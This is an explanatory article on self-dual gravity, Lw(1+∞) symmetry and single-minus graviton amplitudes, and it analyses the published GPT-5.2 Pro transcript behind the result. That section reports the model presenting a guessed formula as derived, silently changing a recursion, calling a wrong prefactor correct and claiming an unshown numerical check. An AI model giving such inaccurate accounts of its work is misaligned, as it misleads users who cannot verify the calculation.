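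Three rows and three columns must be deleted because the rows of the matrix satisfy three independent linear relations, as *Evidence for a New Soft Graviton Theorem* (2014) explains. If fewer were deleted, the determinant would always be zero. In *Graphs, determinants and gravity amplitudes* (2012), Feng and He used the matrix-tree theorem to relate Hodges' formula to the tree formula of Nguyen, Spradlin, Volovich and Wen. Guevara, Himwich and Miller followed their method in *Generating Hodges' Graviton MHV Formula with an Lw(1+∞) Ward Identity* (2025) to rewrite the determinant as a sum over forests of three trees, each rooted at one of the deleted labels.

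Hodges' matrix and the matrix for single-minus decays both have soft factors on the diagonal. The single-minus matrix is triangular, so its determinant is the product of these factors, but this result applies only in the decay region. Hodges' determinant is valid for all generic momenta but doesn't reduce to such a product, because his matrix generally has nonzero entries on both sides of the diagonal.

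## What does the infinite-dimensional symmetry add?

Guevara and colleagues also derived the product formula from a symmetry, without using Cayley trees. The symmetry comes from self-dual gravity, the simplified theory that supplied the one vertex in the graviton recursion. The symmetry generates that theory's classical solutions and, in the decay region, the single-minus amplitudes.

### Self-dual gravity

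General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime. In empty space the curvature has two parts, one for each helicity of gravitational wave, and a spacetime is self-dual if the negative-helicity part is zero. Miller shows that every self-dual spacetime satisfies Einstein's equations for empty space. In Minkowski space the self-duality condition contains a factor of i, so any curved solution is complex. With two time directions, as in Klein space, there are also real curved solutions.

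In suitable coordinates a single function φ describes the whole spacetime. It obeys

□φ = (κ/2){∂_uφ, ∂_wφ},

where □φ = 0 would be the ordinary wave equation, κ sets the strength of gravity, and u and w are two of the four coordinates. The curly brackets are a Poisson bracket,

{f, g} = (∂f/∂u)(∂g/∂w) − (∂f/∂w)(∂g/∂u).

Without the right-hand side, waves would pass through each other unchanged. The Poisson bracket makes them interact.

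In 1976 Penrose found a way to construct the solutions from geometry. The twistor space of flat spacetime consists of a sphere with a plane, described by complex coordinates, attached to each point. One can cut this space in two along the sphere's equator and glue the halves back together with the planes distorted. The distortion can vary around the equator but must preserve areas. Each point of the curved spacetime then corresponds to a sphere inside the distorted twistor space. Bittleston, Sharma and Skinner (2022), in *Quantizing the non-linear graviton*, contrast this with the gluon version, which leaves twistor space unchanged and deforms only a structure built on top of it.

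According to *Mapping SYK to the Sky* (2022), Penrose's theorem matches self-dual solutions one to one with such deformations. Finding the metric for a given deformation is still hard in general, as *W algebra, twistor, and nonlinear integrable systems* points out. But the deformations form a group, so combining any solution's deformation with another one gives a new solution.

### The symmetry behind the solutions

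Every smooth function on a plane generates an area-preserving motion, and the Poisson bracket of two functions measures how much the order of their motions matters. With this bracket, the functions of u and w form the algebra w(1+∞), which is infinite-dimensional because there are infinitely many independent functions.

Miller uses plane waves as the basic functions. Two numbers label each wave, and they turn out to be the two components of a graviton's λ̃. If T_1 is the wave with label λ̃_1, and so on, then

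{T_1, T_2} = −[12] T_{1+2},

where T_{1+2} has the label λ̃_1 + λ̃_2. The square bracket that runs through all the amplitudes is therefore also the number that defines the algebra.

The L in Lw(1+∞) stands for "loop". The distortion can vary around the equator, which gives each wave an integer as a third label. A massless momentum also has three labels, so Miller interprets each element of the algebra as a way to add one positive-helicity graviton to a spacetime.

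The rule for adding a graviton is short enough to try out. Let F be the off-shell current of the earlier sections. To include another graviton s, one sums over all the gravitons i already present:

F with s = Σ_i ([si]/⟨si⟩) × (F without s, but with λ̃_i replaced by λ̃_i + λ̃_s).

The earlier three-graviton current had λ̃ = (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3), with z = 2, 1 and 0. Without graviton 3 the current is [12]/⟨12⟩. Adding λ̃_3 to λ̃_1 changes it from −1 to 1, and adding λ̃_3 to λ̃_2 changes it to −4. The sum is

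(−3/2) × 1 + (−2) × (−4) = 13/2,

which is the value that both the Feynman diagrams and the Cayley trees gave.

OpenAI's announcement credits Penrose with discovering this symmetry, but *Mapping SYK to the Sky* more carefully describes it as "already implicit" in his construction and cites later papers for the algebra itself. The symmetry also extends beyond self-dual gravity. Adamo, Mason and Sharma (2021), in *Celestial $w_{1+\infty}$ Symmetries from Twistor Space*, showed that it coincides with an infinite series of soft theorems for gravitons at tree level, with each successive theorem adding a correction in a higher power of the graviton's energy.

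### Where did the classical solutions go?

Tree amplitudes are supposed to contain the same information as the classical theory. Guevara and colleagues therefore call it a conundrum that self-dual gravity has a rich set of classical solutions, yet physicists believed its tree amplitudes vanished for more than three gravitons.

Miller's review starts with n weak plane waves and solves the equation for φ order by order. The term that contains all n waves is the off-shell current. For unaligned momenta, this current stays finite at P² = 0, so the amplitude vanishes even though the waves interact. Miller attributes this to integrability, the property of having enough symmetries to be exactly solvable, and remarks that the symmetry that generates all the solutions also leaves them with no amplitudes.

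The single-minus amplitudes remove the most obvious part of the conflict, because they are nonzero for any number of gravitons. They come from the same classical equation, with the small ε kept in each factor of 1/(P² + iε). The step from solutions to amplitudes is therefore secure. Resolving the puzzle also requires the reverse step, from amplitudes back to solutions, which the graviton paper does not contain. The paper instead draws a parallel between Penrose's solutions, which come from acting with the symmetry on empty space, and the decay-region amplitudes, which come from acting with it on three gravitons.

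One difficulty with the reverse step is that all the gravitons in a single-minus amplitude have the same z, whereas a typical solution combines waves with different values of z. Someone would have to show how amplitudes for aligned waves determine the way unaligned waves combine.

The other difficulty is the choice of boundary conditions. The factor 1/(P² + iε) is one of several ways to handle the point P² = 0, and *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* gives the gluon amplitude for a general choice. Classical physicists usually choose the retarded version, in which waves spread only into the future, and this changes the signs of some terms. If we keep only the ordinary part of 1/(P² + iε) and drop the delta function, the four-gluon amplitude vanishes. Any claim that the amplitudes encode the classical solutions must therefore specify which solutions, and Klein space has no separate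 past and future that would settle the choice.

*Gravity from holomorphic discs and celestial $Lw_{1+\infty}$ symmetries* (Mason, 2022) offers a possible starting point. For spacetimes with two time directions, Mason describes each self-dual solution by a freely chosen smooth function, and different functions give different solutions. Real $Lw_{1+\infty}$ transformations change only the description of a spacetime, while imaginary ones create gravitons. A direct test would be to expand a solution in powers of Mason's function and compare the terms with the single-minus amplitudes.

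### The same rule for MHV amplitudes

The second derivation borrows its main equation from *Generating Hodges' Graviton MHV Formula with an $Lw_{1+\infty}$ Ward Identity*. A Ward identity is a relation between amplitudes that follows from a symmetry. In that 2025 paper, Guevara, Himwich and Miller proved that the rule for adding a graviton to a current also works for MHV amplitudes in full Einstein gravity:

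M̃_{1⋯n} = Σ_{i≠s} ([si]/⟨si⟩) × (M̃ without s, but with λ̃_i replaced by λ̃_i + λ̃_s).

Here M̃ is the MHV amplitude without its momentum-conserving factor, and the sum includes the two negative-helicity gravitons. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from three gravitons, gives Hodges' formula for any number of gravitons. In the proof, the new graviton attaches to graviton i in one of the forests that represent Hodges' determinant, and some of i's neighbours move from i to the new graviton. Summing over i gives every larger forest its correct weight.

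The four gravitons of the introduction's first table, with 3 and 4 negative, provide a check. Without graviton 1 the amplitude is ⟨34⟩⁸/(⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨42⟩)² = 1/900. It contains no square brackets, so changing a λ̃ has no effect on it. Adding graviton 1 gives

(−1/9 − 5/3 + 3/2) × 1/900 = −1/3240,

in agreement with Hodges' determinant.

Momentum conservation was a weak point of this result. Two massless momenta with different values of z do not add up to a massless momentum, so replacing λ̃_i by λ̃_i + λ̃_s breaks momentum conservation. The symmetry accounts for only two of its four components, the ones that make the λ̃'s add up to zero, and the other two are inserted at the end. This problem disappears when the momenta are aligned, because all the z's are then equal. The sum of two graviton momenta is again massless, and the condition on the λ̃'s is the only part of momentum conservation that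 remains.

Guevara, Himwich and Miller considered whether the symmetry might generate the amplitudes of self-dual gravity. In a footnote, they called this the natural expectation but added that those amplitudes vanish at tree level.

### Building the decay formula

For single-minus amplitudes the identity becomes

M_{1⋯n} = ½ Σ_{i≠s} |[si]| × (M without s, but with λ̃_i replaced by λ̃_i + λ̃_s).

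The absolute value and the ½ come from restoring ε. The factor [si]/⟨si⟩ then splits into an ordinary part and a delta function that aligns graviton s with the others. The delta function's coefficient is ½|[si]|, apart from a factor of −i.

The symmetries of flat spacetime fix the starting value, M_123 = |[12]|. With λ̃ = (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−3, −4), as in the earlier four-graviton example, inserting graviton 1 gives three terms:

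- Adding λ̃_1 to λ̃_2 changes |[23]| from 2 to 5, and |[12]| = 1, so the term is 5.
- Adding λ̃_1 to λ̃_3 changes |[23]| from 2 to 1, and |[13]| = 3, so the term is 3.
- Adding λ̃_1 to λ̃_4 leaves |[23]| at 2, and |[14]| = 4, so the term is 8.

Half of 5 + 3 + 8 is 8, which matches the value from the sum over trees and from the product formula. The ordinary parts also carry the sign of [1i], so they are proportional to −5 − 3 + 8, which is zero, and only the delta function remains.

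To extend the result to any n, Guevara and colleagues use induction. They assume that the product formula holds for n − 1 gravitons, insert one more, and show that the result is the product for n. For the five-graviton example, with λ̃ = (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 3), (1, 9) and (−4, −13), inserting graviton 1 gives these terms:

| Graviton i | Size of [1i] | Amplitude without graviton 1, after the replacement | Term |
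|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 132 | 132 = 780 − 648 |
| 3 | 3 | 135 | 405 = 648 − 243 |
| 4 | 9 | 27 | 243 = 243 − 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 60 | 780 |

The first three terms are differences between successive numbers in the list 780, 648, 243, 0, so everything between the first number and the last cancels in their sum (a telescoping sum). The list starts with the product formula, S_1S_2S_3 = 13 × 10 × 6 = 780. Each step subtracts |[1i]| from the first factor and from graviton i's factor, which gives 12 × 9 × 6 = 648, then 9 × 9 × 3 = 243. The outlier, graviton 4, has no factor of its own, so the last step reduces only the first factor, from 9 to 0.

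The first three terms therefore add up to 780. The term for graviton 5 is 13 × 60, which is also 780, and the amplitude is half the total.

The choice of inserted graviton doesn't matter, provided it is neither the incoming graviton nor the outlier. Inserting graviton 2 gives 364 and 416 for gravitons 3 and 4, and 132 and 648 for gravitons 1 and 5. Each pair again adds to 780. In general, the values for gravitons with labels between s and n form one telescoping sum, the values for graviton n and those with labels below s form another, and both sums equal M.

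### Two assumptions

In this derivation, Guevara and colleagues assume that the MHV identity carries over to single-minus amplitudes. They also assume that the amplitude is analytic throughout the chamber, so that a single smooth expression holds everywhere in it. They apply the identity only when graviton s has so little energy that adding λ̃_s to another λ̃ cannot reverse the sign of any bracket, so they need analyticity to extend the resulting formula to higher energies.

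The recursion from the Feynman rules, which doesn't use the symmetry, directly supports the second assumption, because it rules out walls inside the chamber.

It also supports the first assumption, though less directly. The recursion proves the product formula, and the telescoping sums prove that the product obeys the Ward identity, so the identity no longer has to be assumed inside the decay region. The symmetry argument therefore matters less as evidence for the formula, but this result shows that Lw(1+∞) does act on these amplitudes.

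Guevara and colleagues do not know whether the symmetry determines the amplitudes outside the decay region, but with four gravitons the identity works for any aligned momenta. After the replacement, the three-graviton amplitudes are |[34]|, |[24]| and |[23]|, so the identity reproduces the general four-graviton formula term by term.

The identity can fail for five gravitons. In the earlier example with two outgoing z̃'s on each side of the average (0, 1, 3 and 5), inserting graviton 1 gives 156½ instead of the correct 180. Graviton 1 has too much energy for the identity to hold. Adding λ̃_1 to λ̃_4, for example, reverses the sign of [34].

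With a less energetic graviton, the identity can hold even in this kind of region. If the outgoing λ̃'s are (0.1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 6), inserting the first graviton and summing over Cayley trees both give 23.1. One example does not prove that the identity always holds at low energies. Even if it does, the walls outside the decay region are real, so analyticity alone cannot extend the result to high energies.

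### What a self-dual result can show about quantum gravity

OpenAI's announcement calls the graviton paper "a small step" towards reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity. The main obstacle is that loop diagrams in Einstein's theory produce infinities, and from two loops onwards, removing them requires terms that the original theory does not contain.

Self-dual gravity avoids this obstacle. Its loop corrections stop at one loop and are finite. They produce only amplitudes in which every graviton has positive helicity, and these equal the one-loop all-plus amplitudes of Einstein gravity. Banerjee, Kulkarni and Paul (2023), in *Celestial OPE in Self Dual Gravity*, describe the quantum theory as invariant under w(1+∞). For these reasons, Guevara and colleagues think a complete solution of quantum self-dual gravity is conceivably within reach.

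Self-dual gravity is finite but not unitary, which means that its probabilities need not add up to one. In a unitary theory, nonzero one-loop amplitudes would lead to nonzero amplitudes at higher loops, but in self-dual gravity all higher-loop amplitudes vanish. The theory therefore cannot describe a real universe, and its finiteness does not show how to remove the infinities from Einstein's theory.

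The new amplitudes do not test the quantum side of self-dual gravity either, because they are tree-level, with no loop corrections. The symmetry has so far been less productive at one loop. According to Miller, the standard formula for the all-plus amplitudes was still a conjecture in August 2026, and it does not obey the rule for adding one graviton at a time. Another formula for the same amplitudes might obey it, but nobody has found one.

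"Small step" is a fair description if it refers to the symmetry. Single-minus tree amplitudes occur in both self-dual gravity and Einstein gravity, so Lw(1+∞) now generates two kinds of amplitude in Einstein gravity: MHV amplitudes for any number of gravitons, up to the momentum-conserving factor, and single-minus amplitudes in the decay region. The next test is whether it can also generate tree amplitudes with three or more negative-helicity gravitons. Miller reports that Kevin Costello and Natalie Paquette have a method for gluons, based on the corresponding symmetry, that can in principle produce every tree amplitude.

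## What did GPT-5.2 Pro do, and what did the physicists do?

GPT-5.2 Pro worked out most of the tree calculation in a conversation that OpenAI published as a 110-page printout. A physicist provided the starting equation, decided the order of the work and changed its direction with a few short questions. The conversation doesn't include the symmetry argument or any work by OpenAI's internal model.

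The LaTeX source of the gluon paper, which the physicist pasted into the first prompt, fills about the first 27 pages of the printout. The rest is twelve prompts with their answers. The printout also records how long the model spent thinking before each answer, 5 hours and 29 minutes in all. It doesn't name the person who typed the prompts, presumably one of the paper's authors.

| | What the physicist asked for | Thinking time | What the model produced |
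|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A close reading of the gluon paper's appendices | 30 min 32 s | A summary of the master identity and the gluon recursion |
| 2 | The same calculation for gravity, from a supplied recursion | 19 min 16 s | A guess at the final formula, which was wrong |
| 3 | "go ahead" | 31 min 21 s | The tree formula for the current, with a proof, and the wrong guess as a result |
| 4 | The general case first | 34 min 34 s | The vertices V and V̄, the contact term and the preamplitudes |
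| 5 | An explicit check of the on-shell limit | 26 min 40 s | A derivation of V − V̄, one tree at a time |
| 6 | Four and five gravitons | 35 min 26 s | The correct recursion, explicit formulas and a missing factor of ½ |
| 7 | The "next natural step" | 30 min 27 s | A proof that V vanishes when one graviton decays into the rest |
| 8 | A simplification with the matrix-tree theorem | 26 min 38 s | An explanation of why the theorem does not apply |
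| 9 | Extra conditions that might simplify V̄ | 19 min 50 s | The outlier condition and the product formula |
| 10 | A complete paper | 36 min 33 s | A first draft |
| 11 | A shorter route to the product formula | 17 min 32 s | A second draft |
| 12 | A section on MHV amplitudes | 20 min 14 s | The section, with Cayley trees and Hodges' determinant |

### The starting equation and the tests

According to OpenAI's announcement, the model received the gluon paper as context and "was asked to construct the corresponding amplitudes in quantum gravity". But in the second prompt, the physicist also gave the full unordered recursion for the graviton current, identified the equation in the gluon paper that this recursion replaced, and noted that the bracket [A,B] was now squared. The physicist wrote that the manipulations were otherwise the same.

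The model had to solve that recursion without the colour ordering that the gluon solution relied on. Because it already had the recursion, it did not have to work out how gravitons interact.

The physicist also supplied two tests. Full permutation symmetry was to take the place of the gluon paper's colour identities. The other test was Weinberg's soft theorem, which the prompt stated as

M_{1⋯n} = Σ_{i=2}^{n} |[1i]| × M_{2⋯n},

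without a factor of ½ and without saying that graviton 1 must have low energy. The prompt ended: "Good luck! You are a brilliant theoretical physicist."

The recursion in this prompt has a commented-out label, 68.6, which suggests that the physicist copied it from a longer document. It is unknown whether a person or a model wrote that document.

Apart from text pasted from the model's own answers, none of the next five prompts had more than eleven words. Three of them only accepted a step offered at the end of the model's previous answer. The fourth and fifth prompts changed the direction of the work, and the correct recursion came straight after them.

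### One edge too many

In its second answer, GPT-5.2 Pro proposed that when one graviton decays into all the others, the stripped amplitude is a sum over all Cayley trees on the n gravitons, with a factor |[ij]| for each edge. It wrote that this was the "right-looking gravity analogue to shoot for" and that a full proof was still missing. In its next answer, it presented the same formula as the result of a derivation.

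The formula is wrong in two ways. First, it connects all n gravitons, whereas the correct trees connect only the n − 1 with positive helicity. A tree on n points has n − 1 edges, so every term has one bracket too many. With three gravitons the formula gives

|[12]||[13]| + |[12]||[23]| + |[13]||[23]| = 3|[12]|²,

since momentum conservation makes the three brackets equal in size. The correct amplitude is |[12]|. The answer even listed the left-hand side as a low-particle check, but did not compare it with the known three-graviton amplitude.

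Second, the formula counts every tree. In the four-graviton example with λ̃ = (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−3, −4), the correct amplitude is 8. Without the step functions in V̄, the trees on gravitons 1, 2 and 3 would give 11, and the total is 230 with graviton 4 included as a fourth point.

Both mistakes come from the same passage of the third answer. To take the on-shell limit, the model kept only the delta-function part of each edge's factor and dropped the ordinary part, although the step functions come from how the two parts combine. It then attached the negative-helicity graviton "by one extra edge", without deriving that edge from the recursion.

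The physicist's tests could not catch the error. The formula treats all n gravitons alike, so it has the required symmetry. Its limit for a low-energy graviton exactly matches the soft theorem in the prompt, because both lack the same factor of ½. Even if the prompt's soft theorem had included the ½, the formula would have passed after a rescaling by ½ per edge. A comparison with the three-graviton amplitude would have exposed the error at once, but the physicist did not ask for one in the prompt.

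In its third answer, the model also correctly proved that the known sum over Cayley trees solves the recursion for unaligned momenta. The new problem was to keep track of ε when the momenta align, and there the model had taken a shortcut.

### The general case first

At the end of its third answer, GPT-5.2 Pro offered to continue with the decay region. The physicist replied, "Yes calculate outside of SD first. This is the first step." In the source of the gluon paper, SD is the code for the region where one gluon decays into the others. The gluon paper also presents the general recursion before the special region. The physicist never commented on the wrong formula, so the instruction may have been a correction or a return to the gluon paper's plan.

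The fourth answer was much better. It introduced the contact term, the preamplitudes as sums over unordered partitions, and the two vertices V and V̄ with their step functions. The model called them "retarded" and "advanced". The gluon paper doesn't use these names, but Guevara and colleagues kept them.

The recursion in this answer still partitioned all n gravitons. That can't work, because the λ̃'s of all n add up to zero. Cutting a tree on all n points into groups A and B gives λ̃_B = −λ̃_A, so [A,B] is zero. Every step function would then be evaluated at its jump, where it has no definite value.

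The fifth prompt asked the model to verify, "by performing the explicit LSZ", that the on-shell limit of the tree sum is V − V̄. LSZ reduction means multiplying the current by P² and taking P² to zero. The model had skipped this step two answers earlier. Working through it one tree at a time kept graviton n separate, as the particle going on shell, so the trees were on gravitons 1 to n − 1 only.

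The derivation applies the master identity, which requires a delta function that sets P² to zero. The model dropped this delta function, wrongly calling it redundant, but the conclusion holds because the momentum-conserving factor δ⁴ includes it once graviton n is on shell.

The recursion in the sixth answer used the correct set of n − 1 gravitons and gave M_123 = |[12]|. The answer contained no mention that the set had changed. It also included the four-graviton amplitude as a sum over three trees, and the five-graviton formula that later appeared in the paper.

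The model made an explicit correction only at the end of its seventh answer, and the correction was incomplete. It wrote that the plain sum over trees, which it now called a "natural guess", lacks the step functions, but it did not mention the extra bracket. It added that the plain sum would be right in a part of the decay region where every step function equals 1, but with four or more gravitons there is no such part. If an outgoing graviton's z̃ lies between those of two others, the step function requires that z̃ to be below z̃_n in a tree where the graviton hangs from the higher one, and above z̃_n in a tree where it hangs from the lower one, so at least one of these trees drops out.

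### The factor of ½

The soft theorem in the second prompt was wrong by a factor of 2, and the model found this in its sixth answer. It took the four-graviton formula it had just derived, let the energy of graviton 1 go to zero, and obtained

M_1234 → ½(|[12]| + |[13]| + |[14]|) × M_234.

In the four-graviton example the three brackets have sizes 1, 3 and 4, and the amplitude without graviton 1 is 2. The corrected rule gives 4 × 2 = 8, which is the amplitude. The version in the prompt would give 16. (For this graviton the rule happens to be exact at any energy.)

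The model then suggested that the physicist could remove the ½ by multiplying all the amplitudes by 2. That wouldn't work, because the 2 would appear on both sides of the equation and cancel. Removing the ½ would require a factor that doubles with each added graviton. The physicist accepted the ½, and the instructions for the draft include the line "Also the soft factor has a factor of 1/2". The published soft factors S_a contain the ½.

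For five gravitons, the model described the structure of the soft limit and wrote that it had confirmed the result numerically. The printout contains no numbers or code for this check, so the claim adds little to the evidence.

Nobody in the conversation proved the other test, full permutation symmetry. The model's recursion singles out the negative-helicity graviton, so the symmetry is obvious only among the other n − 1. The sixth answer described full symmetry as "just relabeling of the data", but the physicist had asked for the stronger property that M keeps its value when the negative-helicity graviton trades places with another one. For four gravitons, the paper shows the symmetry with a formula that treats all of them alike. For larger n, Guevara and colleagues state that the symmetry holds but do not give a proof.

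### Who found the product formula?

By the end of the seventh answer, GPT-5.2 Pro had reduced the decay amplitude to V̄. The model followed the gluon proof, and its one substantive addition was to prove the weighted-variance identity for any tree, not only for a chain.

The physicist then asked for a simplification with the matrix-tree theorem. The model had itself brought up the theorem in its second answer, but applied it to the wrong formula. This time it replied, "you can't, because the edge weights are not tree-independent." The same objection appears as a footnote in the paper.

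The eighth answer also included two ways around the obstacle. One was to apply the theorem to the off-shell current, before taking the on-shell limit. The other was to look for special regions where the step functions no longer depend on the whole tree. According to the answer, this might happen in "very constrained" configurations, but it did not identify any.

The physicist took up the second idea and asked whether further conditions, such as "a particular ordering of the zbar", would simplify V̄, ending the request with "precision is key". The model replied after just under 20 minutes with the outlier condition, the reduction to increasing trees, the directed matrix-tree theorem and the product formula, along with examples for four, five and six gravitons.

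The model added the condition that z̃_n must have exactly one outgoing graviton above it. Ordering the outgoing gravitons would not have been enough by itself, because relabelling can always produce an ordering.

The model found the condition and the formula, but only after the physicist had pressed twice for a simplification. The idea of looking in a restricted region came from the gluon paper. The model suggested that such a region might exist for the matrix-tree theorem, and the physicist asked it to find one. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions only the last stage, saying that GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem with "a beautiful and surprising technique (the directed matrix-tree theorem)". But the product formula can also be derived without the theorem, so the outlier condition was the more important discovery.

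### Two drafts

In the tenth prompt, which began "We have acquired a vast knowledge", the physicists asked the model to rewrite the gluon paper for gravitons. In three further notes, they told it to use the region with the outlier, put the tree identity in an appendix, replace the colour identities with permutation symmetry and the soft theorems, and keep the introduction short. They also told it to copy the gluon paper's notation as closely as possible and mark doubtful steps in red.

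The model used red to mark its formula for the subleading soft theorem, the first correction for a graviton of low but nonzero energy, as doubtful. The formula contains a first derivative of the amplitude, multiplied by ½|[si]|. It had the right form, since expanding the published symmetry identity to first order in λ̃_s gives the same structure. The second draft still had the formula in red, with a note about the missing derivation.

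A formula that was not in red turned out to be wrong. For momenta in a general frame, where the first entry of each λ need not be 1, the draft gives the amplitude the prefactor

⟨rn⟩^(2n+2) / (⟨r1⟩²⟨r2⟩² ⋯ ⟨r,n−1⟩²).

This is the square of the gluon prefactor, a natural guess for gravity that gives the wrong scaling because the delta functions multiplying the prefactor appear only once in both theories. When λ_n is multiplied by t and λ̃_n is divided by t, the draft's four-graviton amplitude is multiplied by t⁷ instead of the required t⁴.

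The draft nevertheless says that the prefactor has the required scaling. The model had introduced the prefactor in its third answer, remarking that its precise form was irrelevant, and nobody in the conversation returned to it. The error doesn't affect the stripped amplitude, because every calculation used the frame in which the prefactor equals 1.

In the eleventh prompt, the physicists asked the model to go straight to the outlier region and to add the five-graviton formula as motivation. In the last prompt, they asked for a section on MHV amplitudes to introduce Cayley trees before the reader needed them. Both requests were about how to present the result, and both influenced the published paper.

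### From the drafts to the paper

The paper that Guevara and colleagues posted in March differs from the drafts in several places.

| | The model's drafts | The posted paper |
|---|---|---|
| General prefactor | the square of the gluon prefactor | a different expression, with the correct scaling |
| Four gravitons | V̄ − V | V̄ − V and a formula symmetric in all four |
| General solution | a recursion | the recursion and an explicit sum over diagrams |
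| Product formula | from trees | from the symmetry, then again from trees |
| Soft theorems | leading and subleading, the latter in red | replaced by the symmetry identity |
| Master identity | repeated in an appendix | a reference to the gluon paper |
| MHV amplitudes | a section of the main text | a shorter appendix |

The largest addition is the derivation from Lw(1+∞) symmetry, which takes up one section and one appendix. The introduction is also new. The drafts included little about why these amplitudes matter, while the paper opens with self-dual gravity, Penrose's solutions and the puzzle of the missing tree amplitudes.

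Much of the rest is recognizably the model's text. The section that derives the product formula from trees follows the second draft step by step, with some sentences almost unchanged. For example, "the contributing trees are exactly the increasing trees" appears in both, followed by the same directed graph, matrix and determinant.

An appendix also mistakenly calls the graviton current a "planar" form factor. The word makes sense for gluons in a fixed order, whose diagrams can be drawn on a plane without crossing lines, but not for unordered gravitons. It comes from the gluon paper and appears in the first draft but not the second, so the final text seems to draw on both drafts.

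No comparable record exists for the new material. The conversation doesn't contain the symmetric four-graviton formula, the explicit solution or the corrected prefactor, and Guevara and colleagues don't say who or what produced them. In its announcement, OpenAI says only that the amplitudes "were also found to be consistent" with the symmetry after further interaction with GPT-5.2 Pro. Guevara co-wrote the 2025 paper that supplies the identity, so trying it may well have been his idea, but that is a guess.

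### How much of the work was checking?

According to OpenAI's announcement, producing the result took less time than confirming it, and most of the effort since the gluon paper went into checking derivations and consistency and into writing.

The thinking times fit this description. The model took a little over four hours to produce the nine answers that led to the product formula, and about an hour and a quarter to produce the drafts and the MHV section. Nineteen days passed between OpenAI's post about the gluon paper and the announcement of the graviton paper. The Harvard Gazette reported a week of checking and writing for the gluon paper.

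The thinking times don't include the physicist's work between prompts or any conversations that OpenAI did not publish. The symmetry derivation and the explicit solution came after the drafts, so the remaining days were not spent only on checking. According to the announcement, the physicists verified the final formulas analytically and compared them with known physical limits, but it doesn't list the calculations, and there is no log of the checks.

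The conversation shows why such checks were necessary. GPT-5.2 Pro claimed to have derived an amplitude that was wrong, changed a recursion without saying so, and described an incorrect prefactor as correct. It stated these mistakes as confidently as the correct results around them, so a reader who could not do the calculation would have had trouble telling them apart. The physicist also made an error in a soft theorem, which the model corrected.

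### What the transcript leaves out

A line on page 54, just before the fifth prompt, reads "Branched from Branch · GR FROM SCRATCH". In ChatGPT, a branch is a copy of a conversation that the user can continue in a different direction. The published conversation was branched from another branch, which came from a conversation called "GR FROM SCRATCH". The physicists had therefore started at least two other versions. OpenAI hasn't released them, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed or whether the published prompts benefited from what the physicists had learned in the other versions.

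The branching may also explain a problem with the dates. The announcement calls the published conversation the "initial exchange" about gravitons, but OpenAI had already said on 13 February that GPT-5.2 had helped with the extension to gravitons. The printout is dated 28 February and doesn't show when the conversation took place. The conversation could be the original calculation or a later, cleaner repetition.

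The web address on each page shows that the conversation belonged to a ChatGPT project. Projects can contain files and standing instructions for the model, but the printout includes none of these. It also omits the model's reasoning before each answer and gives only the time the reasoning took.

The largest gap in the record is what the second model did. The paper states that both GPT-5.2 Pro and a new internal OpenAI model "played a significant role at all stages of this project". The transcript supports this for GPT-5.2 Pro from the general recursion to the drafts, but not for the choice of problem or the starting equation. OpenAI's account also credits GPT-5.2 Pro with a role in the symmetry. Neither the paper nor the announcement attributes any specific step of the graviton work to the internal model, whereas OpenAI said that it found the proof for gluons.

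## What have other physicists built on the result?

Two groups have extended the single-minus amplitudes to larger families of theories, and one of them also rederived the four-graviton amplitude by a different method. Neither group explicitly derives the amplitudes for five or more gravitons, but the second group's general formula can be evaluated for those cases, and it agrees with the graviton paper in the two five-graviton examples worked out below.

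### A supersymmetric version of the gluon amplitudes

Brandhuber, Pichini and two colleagues made the first extension later in March 2026. They worked in N=4 super Yang–Mills theory, where supersymmetry gives the gluon partners of spin ½ (gluinos) and spin 0 (scalars). Theorists often test new methods in this theory because it has so much symmetry. They did most of their calculations with Claude Opus 4.6 Extended, an Anthropic model, and confirmed every calculation themselves.

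They combined the amplitudes for all these particles into one expression, a superamplitude. Each particle i has four extra variables η_i, which anticommute, so the square of each is zero. A term with m factors of η_i describes particle i with helicity 1 − m/2. In the frame of the gluon paper, the superamplitude is the gluon amplitude multiplied by

δ⁴(η_1 + ⋯ + η_n),

which for anticommuting variables is just the product of the four sums. The term with four factors of η_1 gives back the gluon amplitude with gluon 1 negative. The term with two factors each of η_1 and η_2 describes two scalars and n − 2 positive-helicity gluons. Apart from signs that depend on the order of the η's, every term has the same coefficient. In the earlier example with A_1234 = 1, two scalars and two gluons with those momenta therefore also have a stripped amplitude of size 1.

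The comparison with the gluon paper exposed a problem with signs in a general frame. Flipping the signs of both λ_i and λ̃_i leaves the momentum of particle i unchanged, but it also flips the sign of every square bracket that contains i. The sign of a composite bracket can therefore depend on the arbitrary choice of spinor signs. In the same example, [12] = −4 and [13] = −1, so the composite bracket [1,23] is −5. Flipping the signs of gluon 2's spinors changes it to 4 − 1 = 3, while flipping those of gluon 3's changes it to −4 + 1 = −3.

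Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues solve this by multiplying each λ̃_i by ⟨ri⟩, which changes sign along with λ_i. The gluon paper had mentioned this option, and its results don't change because all the ⟨ri⟩ are equal in the frame it uses.

### Dual conformal symmetry

The paper's main question is whether dual conformal symmetry, a hidden symmetry of N=4 super Yang–Mills theory, holds for these amplitudes. The momenta of an ordered set of gluons add up to zero, so they form a closed polygon when drawn end to end. Dual conformal symmetry acts on the positions x_i of the polygon's corners. The essential operation is inversion, which replaces each x_i by x_i/x_i² and should multiply the superamplitude by x_1²x_2²⋯x_n².

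The standard proof of this symmetry uses BCFW recursion, which cannot produce the single-minus amplitudes. The new proof inverts one factor at a time:

- The alignment factor contributes (x_1²)² x_2² ⋯ x_n².
- The remaining momentum delta functions contribute (x_1²)³.
- The delta function of the η's contributes (x_1²)⁻⁴.

The product is already x_1²x_2²⋯x_n², so the stripped amplitude A must stay the same under inversion. A depends only on the signs of brackets between neighbouring blocks of gluons, and inversion divides each bracket by a product of three x²'s. If all the x²'s are positive, the signs, and therefore A, stay the same.

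In Klein space an x² can be negative. For four or more gluons, x²'s of mixed sign would spoil the proof, because an inversion could then reverse the sign of (p_1 + p_2)² relative to the small ε that determines the amplitude. Brandhuber and colleagues avoid this by placing the origin far enough from the polygon that every x² is positive, which they can do because A does not depend on where the origin is.

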